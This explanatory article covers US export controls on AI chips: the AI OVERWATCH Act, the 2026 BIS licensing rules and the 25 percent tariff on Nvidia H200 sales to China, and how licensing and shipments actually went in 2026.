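# The AI OVERWATCH Act and US Sales of Nvidia H200 Chips to China

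## Export controls on AI chips before the H200 decision

The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875, S. 4456) is a bill in the US Congress that would limit exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and several other countries. It would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing sales of chips such as the H200, a data-center processor made by the American company Nvidia. Congress would then have a set period in which to block the sale. Commerce would have to refuse all licenses for more powerful chips. The sponsors were responding to President Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026 (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). By December 3, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense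 Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and making or using one mostly involves multiplying grids of numbers and adding up the products. AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), do huge numbers of these calculations at once. Developers use them both to train models and to run them. In training, software repeatedly feeds the model large amounts of data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Developers spread this work across thousands of chips that continually exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the arithmetic.

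The other job is inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A language model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each fragment. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast the model answers, and faster multiplication would help little.

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and does arithmetic at the same speed as the older H100, but it has more memory and reads it faster. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) of 4.8 terabytes per second, and a link to neighboring chips of 900 gigabytes per second. *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H200 has 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more bandwidth than the H100, and that these help most when a model works through long texts. At its listed bandwidth, the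 H200 can read its whole memory about 34 times a second. A model that fills the memory and needs every parameter for each fragment of text can therefore produce only about 34 fragments a second for any one user, though a single pass can serve many users together.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation newer than the H200 and more powerful. The Blackwell B200 has 208 billion transistors and the H200 has 80 billion, according to a table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot, and a chip can process more numbers per second when they are shorter. The H20 is much less powerful than the H200. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market to stay under US export limits.

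### Licenses and who grants them

An export license is the government's permission for a company to send particular goods to a particular buyer. AI chips are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and the government must review and approve the sale of a controlled dual-use item before the item leaves the country.

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists several statutes that restrict American exports, including the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), which governs arms sales, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which governs dual-use goods. The AI OVERWATCH Act takes its review procedure from the AECA and would qualify ECRA. Congress passed ECRA as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and congressional leaders have now chosen the same route for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

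ECRA gives the president the power to control dual-use exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled items, decides which of them need a license for which destination, and issues or refuses the licenses. It can change its rules quickly because ECRA lets it skip the usual step of publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that a six-month delay before the 2022 controls took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment. An administration can use the same exemption to loosen controls. The rule that eased the terms for the H200 took effect on January 15, 2026, the date of its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

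BIS reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy in a process it chairs, according to a Congressional Research Service brief. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that dates from a 1995 executive order, settles disagreements among them. Congress does not take part in the process, and the public sees little of it. BIS told commenters in 2023 that the law requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless releasing it would serve the national interest, with limited exceptions for requests from the relevant congressional committees.

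For each kind of item and destination BIS also publishes a review policy, the standard by which officials judge an application. Under a presumption of denial they start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to depart from it. Under case-by-case review they have no starting answer. They look at the buyer, the likely use and the safeguards, and may go either way. There is a presumption of approval as well. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, shows how one chip could meet all of these standards under the rules of 2023:

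- BIS would probably refuse a license to send an H100 to China, or to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia.
- It would probably approve the same chip for a French company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia.
- It would judge a sale to a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, case by case.

The review standard also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it forecast about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

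### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces US efforts to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors back to 2018. On October 7, 2022, BIS issued controls on AI chips themselves to slow China's military modernization and surveillance programs. It reasoned that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design and operate weapons.

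The 2022 rule required a license to sell China chips that met two criteria. Their processing power had to reach a set threshold, and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), they had to transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. License applications faced a presumption of denial. Because the rule covered only chips that met both criteria, Nvidia could legally sell its Chinese customers chips with the same processing power but slower data transfer, and it did. BIS came to believe that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) credits the agency with admitting the flaw and revising its thresholds within a year.

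The replacement, which BIS announced on October 17, 2023, dropped the link-speed test. In its place BIS put two numbers that have framed the argument about chip exports ever since. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Bit length is the size in bits of the larger number being multiplied. The 2 in the formula follows the industry practice of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet normally includes it already. Weighting by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit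 ones. An exporter adds up the figures for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip supports several bit lengths, reports the highest result.

The second number relates that power to size:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area covers logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometers and below. According to CSET, a Commerce official explained in November 2023 that exporters must count the whole logic die, including its built-in memory, but not separate stacks of memory.

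For the H200, Nvidia's specification sheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that speeds up work on grids in which many of the numbers are zero. The white paper on the Hopper design by Nvidia explains that sparsity doubles the speed of standard operations, and BIS counts only dense operations, those done without it. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, the dense figure that SemiAnalysis also lists. So:

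TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures lead to the same total, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The Hopper die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives:

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Nvidia also sells a lower-power version, the H200 NVL, whose TPP works out at about 13,400. Either version stands far above the lines that BIS drew in 2023 for data-center chips:

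| TPP | Performance density | Export to China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Application to BIS at least 25 days before shipment |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Application to BIS at least 25 days before shipment |
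| Lower than all of these | | No license under the chip controls |

The standard H200 has about 3.3 times both the TPP that triggers the strictest treatment and the density in the second row. It would also have failed the older test, with a link of 900 gigabytes per second against a limit of 600. It scores the same as the H100 on both newer measures because neither formula counts its extra memory.

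In CSET's reading, BIS added a density threshold because officials worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in bulk and train large models on them. Lowering the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 would have addressed that, but it would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Density roughly indicates how modern a chip is, because newer designs fit more computing power into the same area and usually use less energy for it. To close a simpler workaround, BIS also requires exporters to add up the computing power of chips mounted on the same circuit board.

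The 2023 rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries and required licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. CSET gives Alibaba's Saudi branch as an example. BIS feared that Chinese companies would build data centers abroad and train their models there. CSET pointed out at the time that these companies could still rent computing on advanced chips from foreign cloud providers, including American ones.

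Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to fall below these thresholds, which show roughly how much its performance had to be reduced. On a die as large as the H200's, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a performance density of about 2.9, which puts it in the third row of the table. Just below 2,400, the controls no longer apply to it, because they cover chips at that level only if their density is 3.2 or more. Nvidia could therefore freely offer a TPP of at most just under 2,400 on such a die, and the H200 has 6.6 times as much. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* gives a similar but rougher estimate, that the H200 is six times as powerful as any American chip then available in China.

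The gap is smaller for some kinds of work. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so a designer could reduce a chip's arithmetic speed and keep its memory fast. In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith describes the H20 as a chip whose enhanced bandwidth suits it to large-scale deployment of AI, or inference. A chip could therefore comply fully with the 2023 rule, which was written mainly with training in mind, and still be well worth buying.

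### From the H20 ban to the H200 announcement

When Trump began his second term in January 2025, it was still an open question whether the United States should stop sales of the H20, a chip that its own thresholds allowed. In April the administration announced that it would ban H20 exports to China. It reversed course in July and, according to Becher in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. That month the White House also published an AI Action Plan which, as Feith notes, called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries.

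When the H20 became available again, China's government directed Chinese companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely that Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers from competition and press for a better chip. If Beijing was pressing for a better chip, China lost little by doing so, because a much better one was on offer before the end of the year.

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December, the United States announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that 25 percent of the proceeds would go to the US government, a payment Trump called a tariff. The Congressional Research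 Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's "second-best AI chip" and the permission as given in exchange for the payment. The administration extended the policy to the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

The H20, the chip in the earlier dispute, was designed to fall just under the export control threshold. The H200 exceeded that threshold by more than three times and matched the raw computing power of the H100, which CSET had used in 2023 as its example of a sale to China that BIS would likely refuse. Khawam also sees a change of principle, in that earlier administrations had held that national security controls were not negotiable, while the reversals of 2025 made chip restrictions an instrument of trade policy.

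In December 2025, exporting an H200 to China still required a license, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, so Trump's statement did not by itself allow any shipments. In January 2026, BIS replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.

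## How Commerce licenses an H200 sale and collects 25 percent

The January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), kept the license requirement for the H200 but changed what an exporter must do to avoid the presumption of denial. The 25 percent payment comes from a separate document, a tariff proclamation that President Trump signed on January 14, 2026. To see how the two fit together, suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, which will put them in a data center near Shanghai and rent their computing power to other businesses.

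### Which sales qualify

Case-by-case review is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the working memory that an AI chip reads from, and BIS counts all of it, whether inside or outside the chip's package. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, about three quarters of each limit. The older H100 also qualifies. Unlike the 2023 thresholds, these limits include memory bandwidth and omit performance density.

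BIS adds in its summary of the rule that the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation itself contains no such date and only requires the exporter to report how many units it has shipped to American customers. A chip launched later in 2026 would therefore fail the summary's test but could pass the regulation's once it had American buyers.

The route matters as much as the chip. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for everything else:

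- A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai counts as a reexport, so officials would presume denial.
- The same goes for a transfer inside China, for instance if the cloud company later wanted to resell its H200s to another Chinese firm.
- A Chinese company's data center in a third country also faces the presumption, even if the chips leave from the United States.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the license requirement applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries wherever they operate. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance settled a doubt that arose when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide. "D:5" is the regulations' label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

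The limit on overseas data centers has both a benefit and a drawback, according to *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. It stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but it also means that all the licensed chips will be used inside China.

### What goes into the application

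Nvidia files through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and attaches a certification. Unless it supplies the certification or commits to supply it before export, officials go back to presuming denial. BIS estimates that its general application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, and it expected the 100 extra applications a year to add a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork. Gathering the evidence required for the certification looks like much more work.

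Nvidia has to report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power use and interconnect bandwidth, which is the speed of its links to other devices. It must explain any change in these figures since launch. It also reports how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, because American sales set the limit on Chinese ones:

**TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50 percent of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States**

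Both totals are for the same chip, and the American total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Since every H200 has the same TPP, Nvidia may sell China one H200 for every two it has sold in the United States. The H100 has a separate allowance.

Estimates of the H200 limit differ because analysts disagree about how many H200s Nvidia has sold to American customers. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders start from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in all. They assume that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, and half of that gives a limit of 850,000. McGuire treats the two million as American sales and arrives at about a million. The limit would rise if Nvidia sold more H200s in the United States, but Egan and Sanders expect little change because American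 buyers moved on to newer chips in early 2025.

Nvidia must next certify that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This applies to orders for all of Nvidia's advanced chips, so Nvidia would be in breach if making H200s for a Chinese customer delayed an American company's Blackwell order, even if H200s were plentiful. Nvidia must also certify that the Chinese order will not divert foundry capacity, meaning production time at chip factories anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips for American users.

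The remaining conditions concern the customer. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Parties on certain government blacklists may not take part in the deal. The same blacklisted parties and military users may not use the chips remotely either, as they otherwise could through a cloud company.

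To support this, Nvidia obtains and gives BIS a description of the cloud company's "know your customer" procedures, the checks it uses to establish who its customers are. Nvidia also describes the data center's physical security and lists the intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. For a cloud company that serves mainly Chinese businesses, that list could include most of its customers.

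BIS also restricts the use of models and algorithms trained on the chips. The cloud company and its customers may not transfer a trained model's weights (the parameters that training produces) to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. They may not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. If they comply, the Chinese military could neither rent the H200s nor use a model that someone else had trained on them. Nvidia must verify these points, asking its customer if necessary.

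### How the departments decide

A complete certification secures only case-by-case review, and BIS and the departments that review applications with it can still refuse the license. BIS plans to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

The January rule has no timetable of its own. The general one comes from Executive Order 12981, the 1995 order that set up the present review process. It gives each stage a number of calendar days:

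| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments send their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee for Export Policy decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
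| A department that still objects may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board decides by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| A department may take the case to the president | 5 | 90 |

If a department sends no recommendation within its 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. The commerce secretary appoints the Operating Committee's chair, who hears the departments but decides alone. Officials at the level of assistant secretary sit on the Advisory Committee, and cabinet secretaries sit on the Review Board. Some steps, such as waiting for more information from the applicant or checking a buyer abroad, don't count toward the time limit, so a hard case can last well beyond 90 days.

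This formally gives the Defense Department three chances to appeal a sale it considers dangerous, but for the H200, the last appeal goes to the president who announced the policy of selling it. A department could still win an appeal over a particular buyer, but it would have a harder time arguing against selling the chip at all.

### Testing in the United States

Even with a license, Nvidia cannot ship until a laboratory has tested the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and not be controlled by a company from China or another country on the arms-embargo list. It cannot have a financial stake in any party to the deal or earn anything from the export except its testing fee. BIS requires a review of every shipment, but the laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch instead of all 10,000 chips.

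The laboratory checks that the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth are no higher than the application stated. This guards against a more powerful chip being exported as an H200. Nvidia then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and an exporter that was using it loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

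In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) described the testing as a check on the product's "performance and security." But the regulation's list of what the laboratory must confirm contains only performance figures. The list does not include a search for hidden flaws or a way to track where the chip ends up.

These tests also require every H200 bound for China to enter the United States first, which allows the government to collect its 25 percent.

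### The 25 percent tariff

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and without the rule Nvidia would not need to bring the chips through the United States on their way to China. The chips are now subject on entry to the tariff in Trump's proclamation, which the Federal Register published as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It cites the commerce secretary's findings that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

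Trump set a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips, starting on January 15, the day the BIS rule took effect. He exempted chips for US data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry or government, and the commerce secretary can exempt other uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the duty as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States."

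Customs law normally gives an importer two ways to avoid paying duty on goods that are only passing through the country, but the two documents together rule out both. The first is drawback, a refund of the duty when the goods are exported. The proclamation prohibits it, as Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also stresses. The second is to keep the goods in a foreign trade zone, an area on American soil that customs law treats as outside the country for tariff purposes. BIS requires the laboratory to do its tests "in the customs territory of the United States," which excludes those zones.

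In the example, the H200s go from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty to US Customs and the chips pass the tests, and then on to Shanghai. If each chip had a declared value of $20,000, the duty would be $5,000 a chip, or $50 million for the order. Who bears that cost depends on the price that Nvidia and its customer agree on. Khawam writes that China is reluctant to pay a tariff to its main adversary, which assumes that Chinese buyers will bear at least some of the cost. Trump had spoken of a share of Nvidia's proceeds, but a duty on import value equals that share only if the declared value matches the price the Chinese customer pays.

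According to Egan and Sanders, only the H200 and AMD's MI325X are both subject to the tariff and within the BIS rule's limits. They infer that the administration means to approve these two chips but not the H100, on which it would collect nothing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy draws the same conclusion in its memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) and calls the charge an export tax.

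### Whether the payment is legal

The tariff replaced a simpler arrangement. In August 2025, after the administration reversed its ban on the H20, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, called this in effect an export tax and said neither the companies nor the administration used the term, partly because such a tax appears to be unconstitutional. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, asked the administration what legal authority it had for the payments. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), a BIS official said the companies' licenses did not list the payment as a condition.

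The critics' objection rested on two laws, which they also cite against the 25 percent charge. One is the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." heise online's *AI Chips for China*, which follows up a Wall Street Journal report, cites a Supreme Court ruling that the clause forbids taxes that directly burden the export process. The Court allows the government to charge exporters for services, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbor tax on exports because the tax was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect the services that the ships used. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value would easily fail that standard, and the laboratory already charges a separate fee for testing.

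The other law is ECRA, which bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Several former officials pointed to this provision in August 2025. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that BIS has no power under it to impose the H200 charge, because the charge falls on the sales that the licenses authorize.

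The administration answers both objections by saying that the 25 percent is an import duty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House explained that the chips would undergo a "security review" in the United States and that the government would collect the money as a tariff when they arrived from Taiwan. On this view, the Constitution's ban on export taxes does not apply, because the duty is due when the chips come in. ECRA's ban on fees does not apply either, because Customs collects the duty under a different statute and BIS charges nothing for the license. This argument has some merit, since an importer who brought in H200s to resell in Mexico would owe the same duty without applying for a license to sell to China. And if Nvidia made the H200 in Arizona, it could sell the chips to China without paying the duty, which fits the proclamation's stated aim of encouraging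 domestic production.

The scheme's design counts against that answer. Section 232 addresses the dangers of importing too much, yet this duty exempts chips that stay in the country and applies to those that leave. The chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it, and a laboratory in Taiwan could measure their performance equally well. Egan and Sanders say that the two measures together "effectively" impose an export fee, and that the testing requirement might plausibly be a way around the Constitution.

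A court would probably uphold the tariff if it looked mainly at form, but might not if it looked at the tariff's practical effect. The ECRA objection seems weaker than it was against the earlier 15 percent charge, when the companies paid directly for permission. The constitutional objection has weakened less, because the charge still falls on the same goods.

Someone would also have to sue. Nvidia would owe the duty but has little reason to sue because it wants the licenses. The Lawfare article suggests that customers might sue if Chinese demand makes their chip orders slower or more expensive, and possibly some states, depending on their tax laws. A challenge to the BIS rule would also be harder because the section of ECRA that lets BIS skip public comment exempts its decisions from the statute people usually use to sue federal agencies.

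### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Some of the rule's conditions are fairly easy to check. Sales records and customs data should show whether Nvidia has stayed within the 50 percent limit, and a laboratory can measure a chip's performance. The main doubts are about the conditions on American supply and on what happens to the chips in China.

Egan and Sanders think the supply condition "seems impossible to credibly meet." The H200 and the Blackwell chips depend on TSMC's four-nanometer process and its advanced packaging, and TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside these chips, was also scarce. SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 percent of the market, had sold all it could make through 2026. Its American competitor Micron had also committed its whole output for the year and could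 meet only half to two thirds of what its main customers wanted. Because these inputs are so scarce, almost any new H200 uses something that could have gone into a chip for an American buyer. Chips that Nvidia already had in stock would be the clearest exception.

McGuire makes the same point about memory and goes further. He argues that the rule would block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully, but would do nothing about the dangers that led to the controls if they applied it loosely. The result depends on how officials choose to apply it, because he also thinks it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for Commerce to prove that an exporter knew its certification was false. The exporter is predicting that no American order will suffer, which is hard to disprove even afterward.

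The conditions on customers have a different weakness, which is that the people best placed to observe a breach are in China. Egan and Sanders point out that a buyer can pass chips on to someone else, and that a respectable buyer may be a front. They cite the Chinese company Sophgo. In late 2024, researchers discovered that Huawei, which is under US sanctions, had probably used Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Remote use is even harder to detect. The rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen their own customers and report them to the US government through Nvidia, but Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. Egan and Sanders call this reliance unrealistic.

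Civilian and military users may also be too hard to tell apart for the rule to work. Egan and Sanders cite CSET research which found that nearly three quarters of the organizations that had won several AI-related contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. McGuire adds that the Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the most likely buyers of H200s, as a "Chinese Military Company." In his view, certifying that such a company will reliably keep military users out contradicts what is publicly known about its ties to the government.

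Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms before Congress in February 2026, saying that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to Khawam. The remark responds to a complaint that the conditions are too hard on Nvidia, but it does not explain how Commerce would learn that a customer in Shanghai had broken them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the policy more broadly. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes his statement that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology.

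The critics' case is strongest on remote use, because chips that have been moved are easier to find, at least in principle. Egan and Sanders suggest that BIS require location verification, a feature that shows roughly where a chip is, and note that Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. Location verification would help catch a shipment that had gone to a military site, but it would not detect a military contractor renting time on chips that are where they should be.

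Egan and Sanders also point out that the administration can change the January rule at any time or approve sales above its limits, because the rule describes how the administration currently intends to judge applications. Better monitoring would not solve this problem.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS made its next major change to the chip controls in November 2026, this time tightening them. The change concerned remote access from China to chips in other countries, a gap that CSET had pointed out in 2023. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that export regulations did not cover computing power supplied over the cloud. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

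The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS drew the line at a combined TPP of 12 million. For the H200 that works out as:

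12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of H200s that the January rule could allow into China. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds together data centers that share workloads over a network. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If their owner later begins to supply such companies with computing power above the threshold, that change of use requires a license, even if the owner had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue.

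In the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had declined to enforce since May 2025. It began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating in those countries, citing the risk that the chips would reach China. It also tightened the checks that chip factories must make on some of the chip designers that order from them. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

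None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the review policy for H200 sales to China, so the January rule still appears to be in force as of early December 2026. A Chinese company can apply to have H200s in its own data center in China, under the conditions described above, but renting the same chips abroad on a large scale has become harder. That could make licensed H200s more attractive to Chinese buyers than they were in January, if Beijing allows the imports.

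## What happened to H200 sales in 2026

In the first half of 2026 the Commerce Department licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, but Nvidia delivered very few of them, and by November it had stopped shipping them. Much of the obstacle was the Chinese government, which at first blocked imports of the chip and later allowed only small quantities.

### The licenses

BIS normally keeps licensing information confidential. The totals became public only on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish the records. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

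The records include a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, which covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Since December 2025, companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approvals came from just 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, as BigGo Finance reports in *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), which leaves about 300,000 for AMD. The committee highlighted four of the buyers:

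| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69% |

Nvidia had asked for much more. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before the January rule took effect, it applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Companies requested 948,950 chips for Alibaba and its affiliates, and BIS approved 8 percent, according to figures in Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026). BIS may still have been considering some of the other requests in May, so these figures do not show how many it refused. Altogether, the approved H200s would still have used up about two thirds of the 850,000 that Egan and Sanders estimated Nvidia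 could sell to China under the 50 percent limit.

The committee stressed that all four buyers in the table are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. But some joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, as Inquisitr notes in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so their listing is weaker evidence of carelessness by BIS than it looks. Tencent's approval is harder for BIS to explain, because critics of the January rule had pointed out the company's listing when the rule was new.

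BIS kept granting licenses after May. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in July BIS cleared the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE to buy H200s. The totals in the May summary are therefore probably too low for the full year.

### Shipments and revenue

In the May records, BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped." On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

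Nvidia first confirmed in its quarterly report of August 26 that it had sold a small quantity of H200s to Chinese customers. These sales made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia has not published the number of chips, but its total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so the Chinese H200 sales came to less than $962 million. At $20,000 a chip, the price in the earlier example, that would be fewer than about 48,000 chips, or 8 percent of the number licensed. The government's 25 percent would have been at most about $240 million. The true figures could be far smaller, and Kessler's testimony suggests that they are.

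In the same report, Nvidia wrote down $400 million of excess H200 inventory because it no longer expected to recover the chips' full cost. It also left data center revenue from China out of its forecast. After Mast published the records in November, Nvidia said the approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes" and that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China."

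That statement is not a full explanation, but the commercial reasons are fairly clear. A sale needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and either could withdraw it. In early 2025, Nvidia had already taken a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20s that it could no longer sell freely to China. By October 2025 it had earned only about $50 million from H20s under license, according to a summary of its filing by Game Industry Library (2025). A forecast that assumes no data center sales to China protects Nvidia from disappointing investors again.

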